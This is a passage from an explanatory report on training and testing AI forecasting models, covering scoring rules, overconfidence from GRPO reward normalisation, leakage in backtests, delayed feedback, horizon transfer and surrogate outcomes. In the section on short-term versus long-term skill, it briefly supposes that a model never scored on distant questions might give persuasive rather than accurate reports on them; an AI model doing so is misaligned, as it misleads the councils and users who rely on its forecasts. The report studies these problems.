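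Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. Part of the 0.06 gain appears even without any articles, so the model had also learned better default probabilities. The improvement in searching was small but real, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic also made slightly more accurate forecasts from the better articles.

The same team retrained GLM-4.5-Air using Chandak and colleagues' recipe. Its Brier score improved to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened to 0.765 on the other set. The retrained model made fewer searches, perhaps because its training had never rewarded searching. The comparison is slightly uneven because this model gives a probability only for the answer it rates most likely, so the test had to divide the rest equally among the other answers.

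### An update rule that teaches overconfidence

A good scoring rule does not guarantee honest forecasts, because the algorithm that turns scores into model updates can undo the rule's incentive for honesty. All the systems described so far in this section use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and the rest less likely. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread.

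The division is harmful when the outcome is partly a matter of chance. Suppose the model's attempts all lie close to a probability p, while the event's true chance is q. If the event happens, the reward is −(1 − p)², and raising p slightly improves it at a rate of 2(1 − p). If the event does not happen, the reward is −p², and raising p worsens it at a rate of 2p. The average push on p is

q × 2(1 − p) − (1 − q) × 2p = 2(q − p).

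This is zero when p equals q, so training settles on the honest forecast. But the spread of rewards in the group is also proportional to 2(1 − p) when the event happens and to 2p when it does not. Dividing by the spread cancels both factors and leaves an average push proportional to

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

The formula no longer includes the model's own forecast. If the true chance is 0.6, each update raises the forecast on average, even when it is already 0.95. The forecast ends up at 1, just as it would if the developer scored the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference.

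Bereket and Leskovec had shown that the division causes overconfidence on yes-or-no questions. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the distorted probabilities can be too extreme, too even or misplaced. In their experiments, the probabilities became too extreme. With a logarithmic reward, the model's Brier score ended at 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The answer it rated most likely was right about equally often in both cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that the probabilities were worse. Turtel's and Chandak's teams had also left out the division.

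### Leakage from the future

Backtests depend on the model not knowing what happened next, which is surprisingly hard to ensure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways information about later events can leak into a backtest, some of which don't require a document.

A developer in 2035 might collect questions that have already resolved, including one about whether the transit line will carry 40,000 riders a day at any time before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. A model that knows when the developer compiled the test can work this out without knowing anything about transit. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. Developers can prevent the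 problem by using only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test whatever the answer.

Questions written from news reports have a different bias, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. The team that built the dataset subjectively estimated that over 90% of it was too specific in the same way. Even weak classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with more than 80% accuracy.

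This kind of leakage can harm training as well as testing. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints that later questions did not contain. Its forecasting improved when they removed the leaks from the training questions.

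Search engines' date filters are also unreliable. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Chandak's team used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of live search, and stopped a month before each question resolved.

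Filters can remove leaks from live search, but they also remove useful evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) blocked prediction-market sites, discarded pages with late dates and used a language model to check the rest. In one example, the task was to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected a Wikipedia article about the American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement in 2018, and one search returned only an article from August 2024.

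Afifi and colleagues trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, leaving out those that were nearly settled according to market prices. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score on 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5. But answering 50% to every question would have beaten both models, with a score of 0.25, and the market's prices scored 0.189. When the models could see those prices, they all scored close to the market. Comparisons between forecasters therefore mean little unless it is known which ones had access to the crowd's opinion.

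A model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text supposedly ends, only partly protects against leakage. Developers publish the date to warn users about outdated answers, and some later information can still get into the training text. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the safe limit. The training questions in *Future-as-Label* do not meet this standard, because the model, Qwen3, was released in April 2025. Its developer also reported no cutoff. The untrained model's score of almost 0.25 suggests that it was not recalling many outcomes, but does not rule out leakage.

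Even a test without leaks can mislead if its questions depend on the same event, because it then has, in effect, very few independent outcomes. Suppose hundreds of questions about American politics in 2025 all depend on an election that is a toss-up in 2023. A model that picks one winner and answers every question accordingly has an even chance of an excellent score. If it guesses right, it will probably beat a model that reports its uncertainty honestly on a leaderboard. Training can suffer from the same problem, because the model may learn who won the election from one question and use that to answer another. Putting the questions in date order reduces this risk, though Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference when they tried it.

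### Learning from coin flips

A single outcome is a noisy measure of the probability that a forecaster should have given. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, tested how much this noise slows learning. Levy trained three copies of a small model on school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. The first copy was rewarded for getting close to the right answer. For the second, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance, randomly drew 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise, and rewarded the model for getting close to the number drawn. The third was rewarded only for using the correct format.

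After 512 problems, the copy trained on the right answers scored about 0.75 for correctness, and the one rewarded only for format scored about 0.675. The copy trained on coin flips averaged 0.65, below the format-only copy, so the noisy labels usually did more harm than good. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy added a note in October 2026 saying that these experiments had kept GRPO's step of dividing by the spread of the rewards, which weakens the evidence. Five hundred examples is also a small number, and *Future-as-Label* succeeded with ten times as many.

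Market prices are a less noisy label than outcomes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that the better choice depends on how many similar events the training data contain. If the true probability is 0.6, a single outcome has an average squared error of 0.24, while a market price that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of only 0.01. Averaging over N similar events reduces the first error to 0.24/N but does not reduce an error that the market makes every time. In this example, outcomes become the better label with more than 24 similar events. For rare events such as presidential elections, the price may remain the better label for decades, but a model trained only on prices is unlikely to forecast better than the market.

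Training on outcomes can also push a model towards extreme forecasts if it repeats the same questions. Each event either happened or didn't, so the highest reward goes to a forecast of 0% or 100%, whichever matches the result. On the first pass, the model hasn't been trained on the results, so forecasts that reflect its uncertainty earn more reward on average. On later passes, it can learn the result of each question and become more certain without becoming better at forecasting. Lee and colleagues suggest stopping training early. Afifi's team went through its questions only once, and Ye's team chose which version of the model to keep by testing on separate questions.

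### What a ten-year wait costs

A long horizon delays the first labels but does not have to reduce how many arrive each day after that. If a developer asks 500 ten-year questions every day, about 1.8 million will be unresolved after a decade. From then on, 500 outcomes will arrive every day, as many as with a one-day horizon.

When an outcome takes years to arrive, the developer has already replaced the model that made the forecast. FutureWorld can replay stored attempts because a model changes little overnight. GRPO usually compares how likely the current and older models are to produce the same attempt, and limits the size of each update. If the current model reasons in a completely different way, it could learn little from a ten-year-old attempt.

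The developer could instead give the current model the old question and documents from the time. But the training text of a model built in 2036 will cover ten years of news published since the question was asked, probably including the line's ridership. Backtesting only works for events that happened after the model's training text ends, so the horizon can't be longer than the time since then. GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025, and AlphaBet's training questions ran until February 2026, so no horizon in that set could be longer than about seven months. A ten-year backtest in 2026 would require a model trained on no text from after 2016.

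Lee and colleagues point out that an older model leaves more events available for training but is less capable and lacks recent knowledge that would help it forecast. They suggest using past events that models remember poorly, such as comparisons between two obscure quantities, or mixing real events with invented alternatives so that memory becomes less useful. These methods might extend the horizon somewhat, but they seem less promising for a major transit line, because the local press will have covered its success or failure for years.

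### When delay adds to the loss and when it multiplies it

The theory of online learning is about forecasters who answer a series of questions and learn from the results as they go. Their performance is measured by regret, which is how much more reward the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned. With immediate feedback, regret typically grows with the square root of the number of questions, so the regret per question shrinks towards zero.

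In 2002 Weinberger and Ordentlich worked out the effect of a fixed delay when the forecaster can assume nothing about how outcomes arise. Suppose each result arrives d rounds late. The best approach is to run d + 1 separate copies of a good learning method and let them take turns. Each copy receives its last result before its next turn, so none of them has to forecast while waiting for feedback. The cost is that each copy sees only one question in every d + 1. If the method's regret over n questions is at most f(n) without a delay, the total with a delay is at most

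(d + 1) × f(n/(d + 1)).

If f(n) is proportional to √n, delay multiplies the regret by √(d + 1). The forecaster then needs d + 1 times as many questions to reach the same regret per question. At one forecast a day, a level that takes 100 days to reach with immediate feedback would take about a thousand years with a ten-year delay.

Delay does this much harm because the world may keep changing. If conditions shift every d + 1 rounds, the forecaster learns the pattern only when it no longer applies. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends the result to delays of varying length and to forecasters who see only part of each result. It also shows that delay is much less harmful when every outcome comes independently from the same unchanging distribution. Delay then only adds to the regret, by an amount that depends on the largest number of results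 outstanding at once. This extra regret comes from the first wait and matters less as more questions resolve.

Transit forecasting has elements of both cases. A learner could have picked up the long-standing bias towards high forecasts from old results despite the delay. But ride-hailing changed the conditions, and a forecaster who had waited ten years to learn how commuters behaved in 2003 would have found out just as they were starting to behave differently. Asking more questions at the same time would have reduced the noise in the 2003 results without adding any information about 2013.

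### Grading stored answers again

A developer who stores each answer with its date, its reasoning and the documents the model had read can grade it several times. FutureWorld checks for outcomes only once and discards the questions that are still unresolved. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some of those outcomes would become available within days, and leave longer delays to future work. A developer could store a ten-year forecast in the same way and grade it provisionally until the outcome is known.

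Lee and colleagues propose taking those grades from later forecasts. If a prediction market covers the event, its price months or years later can serve as the label for the original forecast. Where there is no market, a model can make the later forecast. The model needs information that was unavailable at the time of the original forecast, because a second forecast based on the same evidence adds no new information about the outcome.

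Suppose the true chance that the line will reach 40,000 riders is 0.6 today. In five years, when the city knows the final route and fares, the chance will be either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. The later forecasts average 0.6, so training on them would lead to the same probability as training on outcomes. They are also available years before the outcome and are less noisy, with an average squared distance from 0.6 of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the outcome.

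This works only if the later forecasts are accurate on average, because the model will learn any bias in them, as it would from a biased simulator. Final outcomes can help correct such bias even when they come too late to train the model that made the forecast. A developer can compare old provisional grades with what eventually happened, find out whether the grading method consistently errs in one direction, and adjust its grades for current models. This check is less useful if the developer has replaced the judge as well as the forecaster.

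Re-grading could also cover questions that never formally resolve, such as Lee and colleagues' example of whether ChatGPT has had a positive effect on English education. A judge looking back after several years would have far more evidence than the model that first answered, but would still have to decide what counts as a positive effect.

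## Whether skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones

A developer who cannot wait ten years for an outcome can train and test a model on questions that resolve within weeks, such as next month's bus boardings, and then trust it to forecast ridership in the tenth year of an unbuilt transit line. The developer is assuming that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

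### What the bet assumes

Short and long questions require some of the same abilities, such as finding comparable cases and reporting uncertainty honestly. But forecasting next month's boardings well is mostly a matter of looking up this month's, which is little help in predicting what the city will be like in 15 years. Skill on short questions carries over only if the abilities that earn good scores on them are also the ones that matter on long questions.

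The model must also know how quickly uncertainty grows. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance that something upends demand for the line, such as a new rival to public transport. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one upheaval in T years is

1 − (1 − 0.03)^T,

which is about 0.25% for one month and 26% for ten years. A model that ignores upheavals adds the square of that chance to its average Brier score. The cost is about 0.000006 on one-month questions and 0.07 on ten-year questions. No realistic number of monthly questions would reveal the error, yet it would spoil the long-range forecasts.

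Finally, the model must answer questions that nobody will score as carefully as those that will be scored. Training on short-term questions has never rewarded it for being right about 2040, so it could treat a question about that year as a request for a persuasive report rather than an accurate one.

Testing the bet directly would mean asking long-range questions and waiting for the outcomes, the delay the developer wanted to avoid. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the same obstacle in forecasting research generally, where the ideal experiments would each take at least ten years to give results. Checking the forecasts after two years would help, but the council would still have to assume that the skill lasted for the remaining eight.

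### How AI forecasters do on questions that resolve soon

On short-term questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices and interest rates, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy found no clear difference between the superforecasters and the leading system, built by Cassi AI (p = 0.41). Cassi's system was also the first from a named team to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market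 questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, although trials have shown that teams forecast better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

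*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more recent contest, in which ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus competed live against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to separate from luck (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

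The market half of ForecastBench is harder to interpret, because forecasters see each question's market price from ten days before their forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date itself. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each have passed if tested alone. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the earlier price, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. With that price they scored 68.1, but repeating it would have scored about 71. A council asking about ridership in the 2040s is unlikely to find an actively traded market whose price it could give its model.

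All these contests use short horizons. A new system joins ForecastBench's preliminary ranking after about ten days and its main ranking after 50, so its first scores reflect only the questions that have resolved by then. No comparison with the 2024 superforecasters can yet cover much more than two years. By August 2026, 57 of the 90 market questions they answered had resolved, so their score leaves out many of the slower questions. The models in the previous section trained on questions with horizons of one day to about three months.

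### How rankings change as the horizon grows

A developer who picks the best model on short-term questions needs that model to remain among the best on long-term ones. Its forecasts don't have to be equally accurate at every horizon, since distant events are harder for everyone to predict. Several studies have compared forecasters at more than one horizon, and the rankings often changed.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested models on 1,367 prediction-market events at different times before each resolved. Accuracy generally improved as the outcome approached. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market price long before resolution, but the market overtook them near the end because traders took in breaking news faster. The models' early advantage over the market mildly supports the idea that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term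 ones. However, 76% of the events were sports, and the models could see market prices, so they may have been making small improvements to the crowd's forecast.

The ranking also changed in a test on share prices. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to investigate a company and forecast its return over 1 to 126 trading days (about six months). A forecast scored 0 if its direction was wrong and up to 100 if it was right, depending on how close it came to the size of the actual move. For example, a forecast of +3% for a share that rose 5% would score 75.

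| | 1 to 10 trading days | 21 to 126 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3, not trained for this task | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The larger trained model was best at short horizons, and GLM-5.3 was best at long ones. This reversal is weak evidence because GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, after many of the outcomes were known, and may have learned some of them in training. It scored only 28 on the most recent of the three test periods. The trained models were trained on tasks at every horizon, so their scores do not show whether training on short horizons alone would have worked. Guo and colleagues also kept only tasks where the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. When they scored every candidate task from the last period, the larger trained model's score fell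 from 54 to 35.

### When more capable models forecast worse

The clearest reversal comes from *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). Up to 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, forecast quantities such as the number of measles cases several weeks ahead. Each model gave its 10th, 25th, 50th (median), 75th and 90th percentiles. The 90th percentile is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below, according to the model's forecast.

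They scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score at every possible threshold (more than 100 cases, more than 101, and so on) and adds up the results. A lower CRPS is better. They then correlated these scores with an index of each model's general capability and flipped the sign, so that a positive correlation means more capable models forecast better. A correlation of −0.42 therefore means that more capable models tended to forecast worse.

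| Data | Horizon | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | Nearest | +0.67 |
| Strategy game | Furthest | −0.42 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| House prices in 19 American cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
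| Simulated epidemic | Up to 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth, then a crash | Up to 210 steps | +0.61 |

In the measles data, anyone who picked a model by its accuracy at two weeks would probably have picked one of the worse models at 20 weeks.

The last two rows help explain the reversal. An epidemic grows by a multiple each week until something stops it. More capable models detect that pattern sooner and project it further, which helps as long as the growth continues. When Merrill and colleagues made the growth linear but kept the crash, more capable models did better again. The problem therefore requires both accelerating growth and a chance that it will stop.

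The error is mostly in the 90th percentile. Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 cases a week, and one model forecasts a 90th percentile of 5,000 while another forecasts 50,000. The part of CRPS that scores this percentile gives a penalty of 0.1 for each case the outcome is below the forecast and 0.9 for each case it is above. If the epidemic fades to 800 cases, the penalty is 420 for the lower forecast and 4,920 for the higher one. If it reaches 50,000, the penalty is 40,500 for the lower forecast and zero for the higher one. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the higher forecast has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of reaching 50,000 is above 10%. Capable models did track the largest measles outbreaks better, but they lost more on the many ordinary seasons when cases stayed low.

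A yes-or-no question can fail to reveal this error. If the question is whether cases will exceed 2,000, the worst possible Brier score is 1, however far the model's upper estimate is from the outcome. On yes-or-no questions about the same strategy games, more capable models forecast better, with a correlation of +0.45. The correlation was still positive when Merrill and colleagues derived yes-or-no forecasts from the same percentiles that had scored badly under CRPS. Most forecasting benchmarks use yes-or-no questions, as does much of the training described in the previous section.

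Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and found that both size and this training contributed to worse long-range scores. On simulated epidemics, the training made the long-range score at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

In most of these tests, the models were given only unlabelled numbers, whereas the council's model would be told that it was forecasting transit ridership. Labelling the data as COVID-19 cases in a named country changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Labels also helped with house prices and measles, but they made no difference with hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise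 them, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth trend had broken, so those results cannot show how often the problem arises in practice. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season over 35 years. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal. Forecasts for a mature bus network probably wouldn't show one either, though a model forecasting a fast-growing new service might make the same mistake.

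### Human forecasts over 5 to 25 years

No AI forecast is 25 years old yet, but some human forecasts are. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about changes to national borders. The team chose these subjects because they change slowly. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

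On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Always giving the overall frequency of change as the forecast would have scored about 0.08. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no measurable difference. Forecasts further into the future were less accurate on both subjects, but the error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders, by roughly 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 on nuclear weapons.

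*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* also measures how often, in the same forecasts, a forecaster would rate an event that happened as more likely than one that did not. Chance would give 0.5. On nuclear weapons at 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and the others 0.89, and the specialists' advantage on this topic grew with the horizon. Even the easiest border forecasts, at five years, reached only 0.86.

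These results give the bet some support. Where specialists did better over five years, they also did better over 25, and accuracy declined more slowly. A developer might therefore trust a model's forecasts further into the future on subjects where its knowledge already gives it an advantage. But only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists, and all the nuclear changes came from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters could give probabilities only in steps of 0.1, and 65% of their answers were zero. Success on slow-moving subjects is also weak evidence of success on fast-moving ones, such as urban transport since the arrival of ride-hailing.

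People also tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63% over a century. Someone who averages the annual figures would still say 1%. A forecaster who makes this mistake can be well calibrated on one-year questions but badly wrong on 25-year ones.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about both the near future and threats to humanity over the rest of the century. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the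 other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The organisers had hoped to use the short-term scores to decide whose long-term views to trust, but they found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The best and worst forecasters both held a wide range of views, so selecting the best short-term forecasters would not have settled the disagreement. Short-term skill may still be useful at long range, but this can't be checked yet because nobody knows who is right about 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a test of forecasts made about eight years earlier.

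### Forecasts of AI progress

Some of the tournament's largest errors were about AI, a subject on which many safety decisions depend. Participants gave low probabilities to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
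| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed predictions about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (seven famous questions in mathematics) that year. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists this among their failures.

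Even people who follow AI closely have had trouble predicting its progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast that, by the end of the year, the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too low. A new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long.

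Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast and others too slow. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* singles out the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, for which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others had assumed that developers would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

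Some experts who spoke to Alexander doubt that there is anything to explain, because even when forecasters are good, events they give a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. This reply is hard to judge, as the tournament results show. If the four results in the table had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But faster progress in language models would make every one of them more likely. If the least likely result, at 2.3%, would happen only when the other three did, the chance of all four would also be 2.3%, so the table may contain little more than one surprise.

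The reply is less convincing for forecasts made in 2025 and 2026. One surprise after 2022 could explain why the tournament's forecasts were too low, but later forecasters knew about it and many still expected too little progress. It seems more likely that they were slow to accept how quickly the field was moving. Merrill's models made the opposite error by projecting growth too far, so a general instruction to trust trends more, or to trust them less, would fix one problem and worsen the other.

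### Advice depends on causes

The council wants to know what difference its decision will make, as well as what will happen. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another occurs, such as the chance that traffic will fall if the council approves the line. A causal forecast estimates how much the approval itself would change the chance of a fall in traffic.

Alexander illustrates the difference with elections and the economy. Someone might ask in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes even if a Democratic victory does no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president makes voters more likely to choose the Democrats and may continue into 2027. The economy before the election is a confounder because it affects both the election result and the economy in 2027.

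Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be.

| Economy before the election | Chance | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 30% | 20% |

In this example, the election has no effect on the economy. The correct conditional forecast of a bad economy is still 56% if the Democrats win and 31% if the Republicans win, because a Democratic victory is a sign that the economy was probably already bad. A voter who read the 25-point gap as harm done by Democrats would be wrong, even though both forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

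To get the causal answer, the forecaster must hold the earlier economy fixed. She forecasts 2027 separately for a bad and a good economy, and weights the two by how likely each was in the first place, whoever wins:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%.

The result is 45% for either party, so the effect is zero. The experts Alexander consulted suggested that AI could do this with many confounders at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for a model. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important confounder. Holding fixed anything the election itself changes, such as tax policy, would hide part of the effect.

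The same distortion could affect the transit line. Councils are more likely to approve lines when they expect their cities to grow, and growth brings riders. A forecast of ridership if the council votes yes would therefore partly reflect growth that the vote did not cause.

Skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over even to conditional ones. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts thought the models still trailed top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement, and they were preparing a new test. Waiting for outcomes provides only some of the evidence needed, because the city never sees how the option it rejected would have turned out.

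### Testing forecasts in games that can be replayed

In a strategy game, researchers can see what happens both with and without a given change. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build rival civilisations over hundreds of turns. Researchers can save a game, play it forward many times from the same turn, and count how often each outcome occurs. They can then reload the game, change one thing, such as whether two players are at war, and count again. The difference between the two counts is the causal effect of that change, with no confounding.

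Researchers can also use replays to find the best available forecast, or come close to it, which they can never do with real-world events. With 400 replays, they can usually estimate an outcome's true chance to within about five percentage points. They can then compare the model's probability directly with that estimate, which avoids most of the luck involved in scoring single outcomes.

Researchers could use the same method to test whether skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. They could train a model on events a few turns ahead, ask it about events a hundred turns ahead, and have the results the same day. The strategy-game results in Merrill and colleagues' study came from Freeciv, though their models had received no special training on it. AI players played the games, and the forecasting models read a written report of the game world at a chosen turn. The reversal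 appeared for the four kinds of quantity that often fell during a game, such as a player's treasury, but not for the number of technologies a player had discovered, which cannot fall.

Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but Alexander argues that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both. This is plausible because confounding works the same way in a game as in an election. The argument is weaker for long horizons. Freeciv has fixed rules, and a model can learn everything that might happen in it. Much of the difficulty of forecasting a transit line over ten years comes from developments like ride-hailing, which no fixed set of rules would include.

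## Using early indicators in place of the final outcome

If a city council asks a model about a new transit line's ridership in its tenth year, a developer could score the model's advice using first-year ridership, which is early evidence of the later figure and is available nine years sooner. Medical researchers do something similar when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because survival takes years to observe. They call such an early measurement a surrogate outcome.

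### When an early indicator is good enough

First-year ridership is probably closely correlated with tenth-year ridership, but that isn't enough to make it a safe way to judge a decision. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Once you know the indicator, also knowing the treatment (the action being tested) must not help you predict the outcome. If the treatment is running trains more often, two lines with the same first-year ridership must have the same prospects for tenth-year ridership, even if only one runs the extra trains.

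Suppose that 70% of lines with a busy first year go on to reach the council's target, compared with 20% of other lines, however often the trains run. More frequent trains raise the chance of a busy first year from 40% to 60%. The chance of reaching the target therefore rises from

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

to

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%.

The city can work out this ten-point benefit nine years early, because the extra trains affect the tenth year only by making the first year busier.

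Now suppose the city instead makes the line free for its first year, which raises the chance of a busy first year to 80%. The same calculation predicts that 60% of such lines will reach the target. But many passengers leave when fares return, and the promotion has used up money meant for better service. Of the free lines, 40% of those with a busy first year reach the target, and 20% of the others do. The true figure is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%, which is lower than if the city had done nothing. Prentice's condition fails here because knowing that the rides were free lowers the forecast for a busy line from 70% to 40%.

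Researchers need data on the treatment, the indicator and the outcome for the same cases to test the condition directly, so they must wait for the outcome at least once. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### Heart drugs that improved the indicator

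Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die than those who don't. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the extra beats with drugs prevented sudden deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, the patients had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so by the early indicator, the treatment had worked in all of them.

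The investigators gave 755 patients the drug encainide or flecainide, and 743 a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The totals, which the medical digest Journal Watch also reported, mean that 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators did not know why, but Prentice's condition must have failed, since if it had held, fewer extra beats should have meant fewer deaths.

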